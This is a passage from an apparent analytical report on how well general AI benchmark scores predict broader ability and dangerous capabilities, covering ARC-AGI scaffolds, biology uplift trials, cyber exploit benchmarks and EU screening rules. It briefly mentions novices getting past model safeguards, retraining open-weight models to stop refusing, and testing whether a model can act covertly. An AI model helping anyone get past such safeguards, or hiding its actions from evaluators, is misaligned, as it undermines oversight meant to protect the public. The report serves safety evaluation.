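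The experiment found no clear boost, but it could have missed a real one. Castillo puts the average 95% interval at about ±0.6 points, on a scale with four points between the worst rating and the best. At that width, a developer's boost would have to be nearly 0.9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The estimates for the exact combination are especially uncertain because each rests on three drawings. Four times as many drawings would halve the intervals, and this would still be cheap because the whole experiment cost about $80.

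The regression also compares each developer with the average developer, so it could not detect whether all seven had trained equally hard on pelicans riding bicycles. That scene would have appeared easier, and no developer would have stood out. The poor raw ranking is the only evidence against this possibility.

Castillo also looked for signs of memorised pictures. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and this was the only combination in which every drawing did. But 81% of all drawings with bicycles and 78% of all drawings with pelicans also faced right, as did 20 out of 21 drawings in two other combinations. The scenery around the pelicans was no more repetitive than in other scenes. For example, every drawing of a flamingo on a boat included a sun.

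The experiment can't detect training on SVG drawing in general, because such training would improve all 48 scenes and the regression couldn't separate the improvement from the model's ordinary skill. Castillo notes that Google DeepMind openly works on SVG drawing, and suspects that other developers do so more quietly. For anyone using the pelican as a proxy, general SVG training matters more than training on the exact prompt. It would improve Willison's flamingo as well as his pelican, and both drawings would then be little evidence of whether the model could fix a program or read a contract.

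To check for general drawing practice, an evaluator would need control tasks that involve no drawing. Castillo's ratings could serve as one side of that comparison, but they cover seven models, so the result would be rough. They also include neither of the two models Willison compared, so the cause of Qwen's win in April remains unknown.

### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests devised by the researcher François Chollet and run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The first two versions use static puzzles made of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games. On each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but it is not told the rules or the goal. To score 100%, it has to complete every level as efficiently as a typical person playing for the first time.

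The Foundation has a reason to expect scores on this narrow format to reflect wider ability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games, like real tasks, require a model to deal with novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt. However, the test is expensive, with a single run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costing between $17,000 and $50,000.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch and 7.8% in July, the latter from GPT-5.6 Sol. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, so its ARC-AGI-3 score badly understated its general ability.

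OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the official scaffold. This software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from the visible record and some brief notes. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

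ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. In the official setup, Claude Opus 5 had just scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's 38.3% doesn't reverse that order, because it came from the public games and Opus 5's score came from unpublished ones. On the official scaffold, Sol scored noticeably higher on the public games than on the unpublished ones.

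Other software had an even larger effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games without any further training. The procedure used the stronger model for a second attempt at any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. This inflates the total somewhat, but it could not account for a rise from near zero to 99%.

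In September the Foundation began reporting scores under two setups. In the Standard setup, every model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the Provider Adapter setup, the model also keeps its reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, using features its developer built for the purpose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

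| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of setup mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than in the Standard setup at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level.

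Readers who don't know about the two setups can easily misinterpret the scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. Astra had used the adapter, but Sol hadn't. In the Standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but about 40% of the apparent gain came from the change of software and settings.

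In November, which model came first depended on the setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Standard scores for three leading models, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists higher scores for all three. The page doesn't label the setup, but its figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores that Faisal reports, so its figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score too.

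| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put Fable 5.2's Standard score at 79%, which would give the same order. Fable leads Astra by about ten points in the first setup and trails it by two in the second. That reverses one of the three pairs of models, so Kendall's rank correlation between the two setups is only 0.33, even though the games are the same. Argon is 31 points behind the leader in the first setup and less than three behind in the second, where all three models are so close to the maximum that their order means little.

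The adapter is closer to how customers use these models, so it better predicts what a model can do in a finished product. The Standard setup gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on access to their earlier reasoning, and without it their scores may reflect how well they handle an unfamiliar restriction. An evaluator who had fitted a relationship between Standard scores and some broader target couldn't apply it to adapter scores.

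Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose similarly a little earlier. The best verified commercial model scored 37.6% in December 2025, according to ARC Prize, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026. The Foundation's results page has scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 for 19 entries. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is high, at 0.89, but the nine entries that scored between 89% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2 range from 8% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this spread comes from the different setups, though Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both tested before the adapter was available. Sol scored two points higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 and 22 points lower on ARC-AGI-3.

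A system built just for these puzzles can also score well without broad ability. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, although the two faced different sets of tasks. A model that small can't have anything like the range of Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator therefore has to know whether a score came from a general-purpose model or a specialised puzzle solver.

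### What weakened each test

None of these researchers attributed the problem to leaked test questions. The ARC Prize Foundation reports leading scores only on tasks it keeps private, to reduce contamination and overfitting (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Keeping the tasks private did not protect the benchmark against a change of scaffold.

ImageNet scores continued to predict results on photographs from the web but were a poor guide to results on eye scans or diseased leaves. A decade of competition for higher scores may have contributed, as Goodhart's law would suggest, but Fang and colleagues leave open whether researchers had over-optimised for the benchmark. Testing models on a few practical datasets would have helped, unlike adding more ImageNet photographs or imposing stricter secrecy.

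The case against the pelican test is the least certain. It rests on one reversal, and nobody has measured how well the drawings tracked usefulness before or after it. Repeated drawings, judged by people who don't know which model made them, would show whether the reversal was luck. If it wasn't, scores on tasks that don't involve drawing could show whether developers' work on SVG had made the drawings a worse guide to usefulness.

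ARC-AGI-3 lost much of its value for comparing leading models within eight months, because adapter scores are now nearly all at the top. Standard scores still separate the models for now. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. No earlier model will have a score on it, so anyone who wants to use it as a proxy will first have to run it on a range of older models.

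## Whether general scores track dangerous capabilities

A model that has learned a lot of biology has probably learned some that could help someone cause harm. A general score should therefore predict roughly how much hazardous knowledge a model has. It may be much worse at predicting what the model can do with that knowledge, or what a person could do with the model's help.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

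In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety really measure general capability. They put 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and a medical exam, on a common scale and took the first principal component, which explained about 71% of the variance. A model's position on this component was its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

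One of the safety benchmarks was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Its correlations with general capability were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity. They are negative only because Ren and colleagues reversed the scores so that higher meant safer. More capable models tended to know more in all three fields, and the correlations were slightly stronger than the one for GPQA's ordinary science questions (0.777). Training compute predicted WMDP scores about as well as general capability did.

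These correlations would be lower among models of similar ability. The sample ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. If the spread in ability were three tenths as wide, a correlation of 0.875 would fall to about 0.48 under the range restriction formula. Most of the 12 ordinary benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, like WMDP, so part of the agreement may come from the shared format.

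### Harder tests of laboratory and hacking skill

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tests the same four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions and on the harder task of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Code World Model (CWM) is a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta built for programming. The table shows percentages.

| Model | WMDP biology | Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | Errors in lab protocols (BioLP-Bench) | WMDP cyber | Hacking challenges (Cybench) |
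|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 27.3 | 15.9 | 70.5 | 17.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 40.7 | 25.0 | 61.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 25.7 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 25.0 |
| CWM | 78.1 | 23.8 | 17.7 | 63.6 | 25.0 |

All four models did well on WMDP's biology questions, but none got more than a quarter of BioLP-Bench right. In BioLP-Bench, the model reads a protocol and must explain in its own words which mistake would make the experiment fail, while ignoring harmless changes. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored equally on WMDP, but gpt-oss-120b scored 9 points higher on BioLP-Bench and 13 points higher on VCT, a test of practical problems in virology experiments.

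The models' order changed too. CWM came last on WMDP's biology questions and second on BioLP-Bench. The rank correlation between the two tests is zero, but with only four models that is weak evidence. The reversal between CWM and Qwen3-Coder is stronger evidence. Qwen3-Coder led by about 5 points on WMDP and CWM led by about 5 on BioLP-Bench, and chance would not easily explain gaps that large.

The multiple-choice format isn't the whole explanation. Meta also wrote 400 multiple-choice questions about protocols for harmless organisms that resemble dangerous ones. Qwen3-Coder scored highest, at 51%, and CWM scored lowest, at 44%. The rank correlation with WMDP was only 0.2, but the margins of error here were nearly 5 points either way, so most of the order could be due to chance.

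In cybersecurity, the models' order on Cybench was almost the reverse of their order on WMDP. Llama 4 Maverick had the best knowledge score but solved the fewest challenges, while gpt-oss-120b had the worst knowledge score and solved the most. But the difference between them was only four challenges out of 40. When the models tried to break into ten virtual machines, the share of steps they completed put them in nearly the same order as WMDP, though none of the four took over a single machine. WMDP scores would therefore have given an evaluator little basis for choosing which of these models to test more thoroughly.

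### What people can do with a model's help

Virology troubleshooting questions are closer to laboratory work than WMDP's questions are, but they still don't test the work itself. According to a researcher writing for METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on such questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could use it to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them.

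*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of the time, while the rest had only the internet.

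Only 5.2% of the people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Nine people finished in all, so the true success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to two and a half times that rate. Partial progress is more informative. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. A later analysis of all five tasks estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

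The results were much better when the tasks stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices answered about 5% of difficult biology questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with models. On VCT, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, above the 0.222 experts scored without AI. Models did not help on one long virology task, possibly because every participant received the most useful scientific paper at the start.

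*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift, the help a model gives, by dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it. The ratio is about 5.4 for VCT and about 0.8 for the core laboratory tasks. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so differences between model generations can't easily explain the gap.

Some of the gap comes from how people use models. In the computer study, models working alone often outscored the people they were helping. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, while assisted novices scored 0.253. The laboratory work also required skills that a model could describe but not perform, such as handling equipment and keeping cells alive. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. And the models often recommended the wrong genetic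 sequences and reagents.

Running a trial like this for every new model would take too long. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from ordinary benchmark scores, then keeping human trials for spot checks and for models with high predicted uplift. They would also require a harmless proxy task to predict results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 before anyone relies on it for a dangerous task. That is a low bar, since it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and the typical error would still be 87% as large as from always guessing the average.

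The regression would also need uplift results for many models, but few exist, and those don't improve smoothly with capability. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports three trials in which biologists with PhDs wrote a plan for recovering a virus, and experts counted the errors that would make the plan fail. The average was 5.6 errors with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The groups had only 10 to 12 people, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, so the worse result for Opus 4.6 may not mean that it was less helpful. A regression fitted to such data would be very uncertain.

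### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview's cyber scores

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch's general index. The released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

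This doesn't show that the jump was bigger than expected from the model's general capability, because Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with the earlier trend in cyber scores, and the model was also above the trend in Anthropic's version of the general index. A direct test would plot the cyber index against the general index for many models and check whether Mythos Preview lies above the trend line.

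Two later Claude models come closer to such a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives it a general score of 162.1, almost the same as the 161.3 of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which has 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Mythos 5 wrote 132 exploits that gave it full control over what the program ran, Opus 5 wrote 99, and the older Opus 4.8 wrote two. So a general score would have correctly predicted that Opus 5 is far more capable than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, but not that Opus 5 would write a quarter fewer exploits than Mythos 5.

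The average ExploitBench score also hides most of this difference. The benchmark awards up to 16 points per flaw for steps towards full control. Under the more favourable setup, Mythos 5 averaged 10.8 and Opus 5 averaged 10.1. If the danger comes mainly from complete exploits, an evaluator should count those instead of relying on the average score.

An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and the evidence for a jump in finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI's cyber index mostly measures exploitation, and the public benchmarks for finding flaws were already too easy. Serious flaws reported across 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so some of the rise may come from more searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos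 Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Some small open models could also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. Epoch AI thinks the clearest improvement was in judging which flaws are real and how serious they are.

A single cheap cyber test could easily have missed the jump. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on Cybench and on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws. GPT-5.5 also scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare the two models, so they looked about equal. The newer, harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the gap. Some early comparisons had also used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

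### A general score as evidence about AI research

Anthropic used a general score to assess whether its models were speeding up AI research. Its index, AECI, is a version of the Epoch index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plotted its best models' scores over time, split the line in two at a chosen model, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. If scores had risen by 10 points a year before the split and 25 points a year afterwards, this slope ratio would be 2.5.

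With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the split. The choice matters because the later line passes through very few models, so one strong model can make it much steeper. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic acknowledges that another reasonable set could give a different score.

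Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress, and the range of ratios runs from just below two to more than twice that. The slope also can't show why progress sped up. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI wasn't responsible for a doubling:

- Staff involved in the main advances said that they had made them without much help from AI.
- The slope reflects the work that produced Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up later work.
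- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, and Anthropic calculated that overall progress would less than double.
- Several early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be exaggerated.

The first reason would be the strongest if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic published few details because the research is sensitive. None of the four reasons depends on the AECI score. Anthropic asked the question because of the score, but had to answer it with interviews, surveys and experience of using the model.

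Direct tests of AI research are also imperfect measures of dangerous ability. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the automated research tasks that Anthropic had once used to rule out dangerous ability, yet staff who worked with it daily did not think it was close to replacing them. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had equal general scores but did better on different tasks. Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold improvement on a hard task about speeding up language model training, compared with 8-fold for Mythos 5, while Mythos 5 did better at forecasting and at writing a compiler.

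### Conclusions that rest on an earlier model

If a new model scores no higher than an earlier one on a general measure of capability, a developer may reuse the earlier model's risk assessment. Anthropic did this for parts of its assessment of Opus 5, though it used the comparison differently for each risk.

| Risk | Conclusion about Opus 5 | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Treat it as able to help significantly | Broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic already treats this way |
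| New chemical and biological weapons | Below the level of concern | Weaker than Mythos 5 in this field |
| Harm from a misaligned model | Very low risk | No more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and no more worrying in its behaviour |
| Automated AI research | Below the level of concern | General score level with Mythos 5, but staff experience counted most |
| Cyberattacks | Safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on cyber tests |

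Only the conclusions about known weapons and misalignment are based directly on an earlier model's overall capability. If Opus 5 is less dangerous with known weapons than its general ability suggests, the result is unnecessary safeguards. The conclusion about misalignment is less cautious, because a model can match Fable 5 overall and still be better at a skill relevant to this risk, such as hiding its actions. Anthropic therefore also tested Opus 5's behaviour and its ability to act covertly.

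Because Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5 in chemistry and biology, it ran only automated tests, without expert attempts to misuse the model or trials with human participants. On those tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes better. It scored 0.59 on VCT, and Mythos 5 scored 0.56.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model, partly because of its results on a longer task. Each model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 designs the first time and none the second, because it spent too long checking its own work. These results show that good scores on short tests don't guarantee success on a long project, but they come from only three runs. Better instructions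 or software might stop the excessive checking, so Opus 5's real ability may be higher than these runs suggest.

### Training, tools and refusals

The choice of training data can make a model more or less dangerous in a particular field than its general score suggests. A model trained on thousands of hacking exercises may be more dangerous in cybersecurity than its score suggests, while one trained without virology papers may be less dangerous in biology. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, which may help explain why the model trails Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

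Training in a related skill doesn't always strengthen a dangerous capability. CWM matched some larger models on software engineering tests, but on Meta's cyber tests it generally did no better than the three models it was compared with, so a programming proxy would have overestimated its hacking ability. Mythos Preview was stronger than earlier Claude models on most tests but did worse than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on one test of evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Anthropic later warned that parts of this test give variable results, so the lower score may not reflect a real weakness.

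Tools can make a model more dangerous without any change to the model. On questions about biology papers, all four models in Meta's report did much better when they could search the papers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can now run some biological design software on their own, whereas earlier models could only explain how to use it. An agent that runs programs well may therefore be able to do biological work that its biology exam score wouldn't predict. Meta points out that good tools can also hide differences between models, so a test with tools may be a poor way to rank the models themselves.

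A model that refuses to answer test questions appears less able than it is. On some Cybench challenges, gpt-oss-120b described a general strategy but didn't carry it out, which may be one reason it solved none of the hardest ones. Anthropic avoids this problem in biology by also testing a version of each model without its safeguards.

A model's general score is only weakly related to how readily it helps with harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' ratings on a popular leaderboard and how safely they behaved. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found no clear relationship between hazardous biological knowledge and refusal rates. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks, measuring their hazardous knowledge, their resistance to repeated attempts at misuse, and how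 harmful their answers were when they complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, but with so few models, none is clearly different from zero.

An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do if misused shouldn't count refusals as inability. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, and Meta did not include such retraining in its tests of CWM. Even the safeguards on commercial models may not be much of an obstacle. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the novices with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

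## Cheap screening in safety frameworks and regulation

An evaluator can run a cheap test on every model and save the expensive, full evaluation for those that reach a screening threshold. This saves money on every model below the threshold, but some of those models may be dangerous.

A false alarm sends a safe model to full evaluation, which takes money and specialists' time and perhaps delays release by a few weeks. A miss usually does much more harm. The developer may release a dangerous model with safeguards designed for a harmless one, and if the model has open weights, nobody can take it back. A miss is also hard to notice, because the evaluator never runs the test that would have revealed the danger.

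These costs determine how cautious a screen should be. A full evaluation is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance that the model is dangerous multiplied by the harm the evaluation would prevent. Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million and missing a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of avoidable harm. A full evaluation is then worthwhile for any model with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous.

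### How many models a screen has to flag

An invented example shows how much work a screen can save. Suppose dangerous capability and proxy scores both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. The most capable 5% of models are dangerous, so the danger line is at 1.645. The evaluator wants to catch 95% of the models exactly at this line, which are the hardest dangerous models to catch.

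If the proxy's correlation with dangerous capability is r, models at the line have an average proxy score of 1.645r. Their scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). On any bell curve, 95% of cases lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the evaluator needs

threshold = 1.645r − 1.645√(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is 1.48 − 0.72 = 0.76, and the screen flags about 22% of all models. With a correlation of 0.7, the threshold drops to just below the average, and the screen flags about 51%. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous.

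| | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.76 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| Models flagged | 223 | 509 | 726 |
| Dangerous models flagged | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| Safe models flagged | 174 | 460 | 678 |

All three screens catch nearly every dangerous model, because most dangerous models are well above the line. They differ in how many false alarms they produce. The best proxy avoids more than three quarters of the full evaluations, and the worst avoids barely a quarter. An evaluator who screens only leading models may get results close to those in the last column, since range restriction can reduce a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.5.

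A screening threshold that catches 95% of models at the danger line may still not be cautious enough. With a correlation of 0.9, a model exactly at the threshold has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. That threshold makes sense if missing a dangerous model is about 70 times as bad as running a full evaluation. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the evaluator should lower the threshold to 0.33 and flag 37% of all models.

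### Training in the dangerous field

These figures are reliable only if new models follow the same pattern as the old ones. A developer might train a model on hacking exercises that raise its dangerous capability by one standard deviation but don't change its proxy score. If that training brings the model just to the danger line, the model was at only 0.645 before, and its proxy score still reflects that lower level.

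With a correlation of 0.9, specially trained models at the line have an average proxy score of 0.58, below the threshold of 0.76. The screen now misses about two thirds of them, instead of 5%. To catch 95% of them, the evaluator would have to lower the threshold to −0.14 and flag 55% of all models.

The weaker proxy, with a correlation of 0.7, misses only about a quarter of these models. It does better because its threshold was already low enough to flag half of all models. A high correlation allows a high threshold, which leaves little protection if the correlation no longer holds. Evaluators can't detect this weakness from old scores if few earlier models had special training, so they also need to know what a new model was trained on.

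### Cheap tests in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

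Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the law behind the Code by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

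Under the Code, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points, which may depend on time, training compute or who has access to the model, and must justify their choice. A worrying result can lead to a broader assessment or a full one. These tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour and elicitation. Every model the rules cover needs a full assessment before release, even if it scores low on the lighter tests.

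In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a developer would run light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each stage of later training, and before giving the model new tools or letting more teams use it. Effective compute is the amount of training computation, adjusted for improvements in method. METR does not claim that following the draft would be enough to make risks acceptable.

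Such frequent checks are practical only with quick tests. If effective compute grows a thousandfold during training, it doubles about ten times. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so ten full evaluations run one after another would take at least 200 business days.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 of the Code uses cheap tests differently. If a developer can show that a new model poses no more of a particular risk than an earlier one, some duties no longer apply to the new model. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Once the developer has shown that Opus, the largest, is safe and has given the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them.

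The developer first needs a safe reference model, normally one that has completed the full assessment with acceptable risks and whose report the AI Office has received. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer can meet this condition by having all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is unacceptable.

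A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference without completing the Code's assessment. This is a weakness, because some of those models were already strong in dangerous fields. OpenAI's o3, for example, had outperformed most virology experts on troubleshooting questions by early 2025. The requirement that there be no other grounds for concern could rule out such a model, but the developer is the first to judge whether such grounds exist.

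The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art.
- There are no known differences in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

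The benchmark condition is stricter than a single-task proxy because it covers every relevant benchmark, and developers must run them all to the Code's full standards, including strong elicitation. Without an allowance for error, it would be too strict. If two models were equally capable, the newer one would have only about a 3% chance of scoring no higher on each of five independent benchmarks.

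Whether a model passes can therefore depend on how large the allowance is. On 200 questions, two models that should both score 60% would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.03 higher than Mythos 5 on virology troubleshooting, so it would fail a strict comparison on that test and pass a looser one. The Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

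At the same time, developers must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. A cautious developer might therefore require the new model to score clearly lower than the reference model, while another might dismiss a slightly higher score as noise. The Code doesn't specify a number for either allowance.

Developers also decide which benchmarks are relevant. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that existing rules leave developers considerable discretion over biological evaluations, and that differences in methods, baselines and report formats make the results hard to compare. For similar reasons, Martino Lena proposes a public list of the choices behind safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation. An entry in that list for Appendix 2 could name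 the benchmarks that a developer considered and left out.

The other two conditions cover changes that the benchmarks might miss. A developer that has trained the new model on hacking exercises knows about that difference and must consider it, even if the scores haven't changed. This requirement addresses the failure in the worked example, but it works less well for abilities that arise unexpectedly, because it covers only known differences and foreseeable effects.

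A similarly safe model is exempt from several duties:

| Usual duty | What changes for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluators test the model for the risk | Not required |
| Outside evaluators get free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| The developer updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
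| The developer publishes a summary of its report, if this is needed to assess or reduce risks | Not required |
| The developer publishes a summary of its safety framework, if needed for the same purpose | Not required if all its models qualify |

The developer still has to assess the model and explain to the AI Office how it meets each condition, so the exemptions save less testing than they may seem to. They mostly remove outside scrutiny, which could have shown that the benchmark comparison was misleading.

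If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the duties it skipped. Small increases could still build up over several generations, because Appendix 2 doesn't expressly prevent a similarly safe model from becoming the next reference once it has completed the full assessment. If each of five successive models scored 2 points higher than its reference, the last would be 10 points above the original reference. Also comparing each new model with the original would reveal the total increase.

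The rule is most convincing for the models in Campos's example. Benchmark scores rise steadily with size within a family, so a smaller model with similar training and safeguards probably has weaker dangerous capabilities. But the text also lets a developer compare models from different generations, which may have equal scores despite having different strengths.

The Code makes a similar comparison for security, exempting developers from protecting a model against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. This is reasonable if the open model is better at everything, since a thief could download the open model instead. But a model that is weaker overall and better at hacking would still be worth stealing, and the Code doesn't specify how developers should compare capabilities.

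### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

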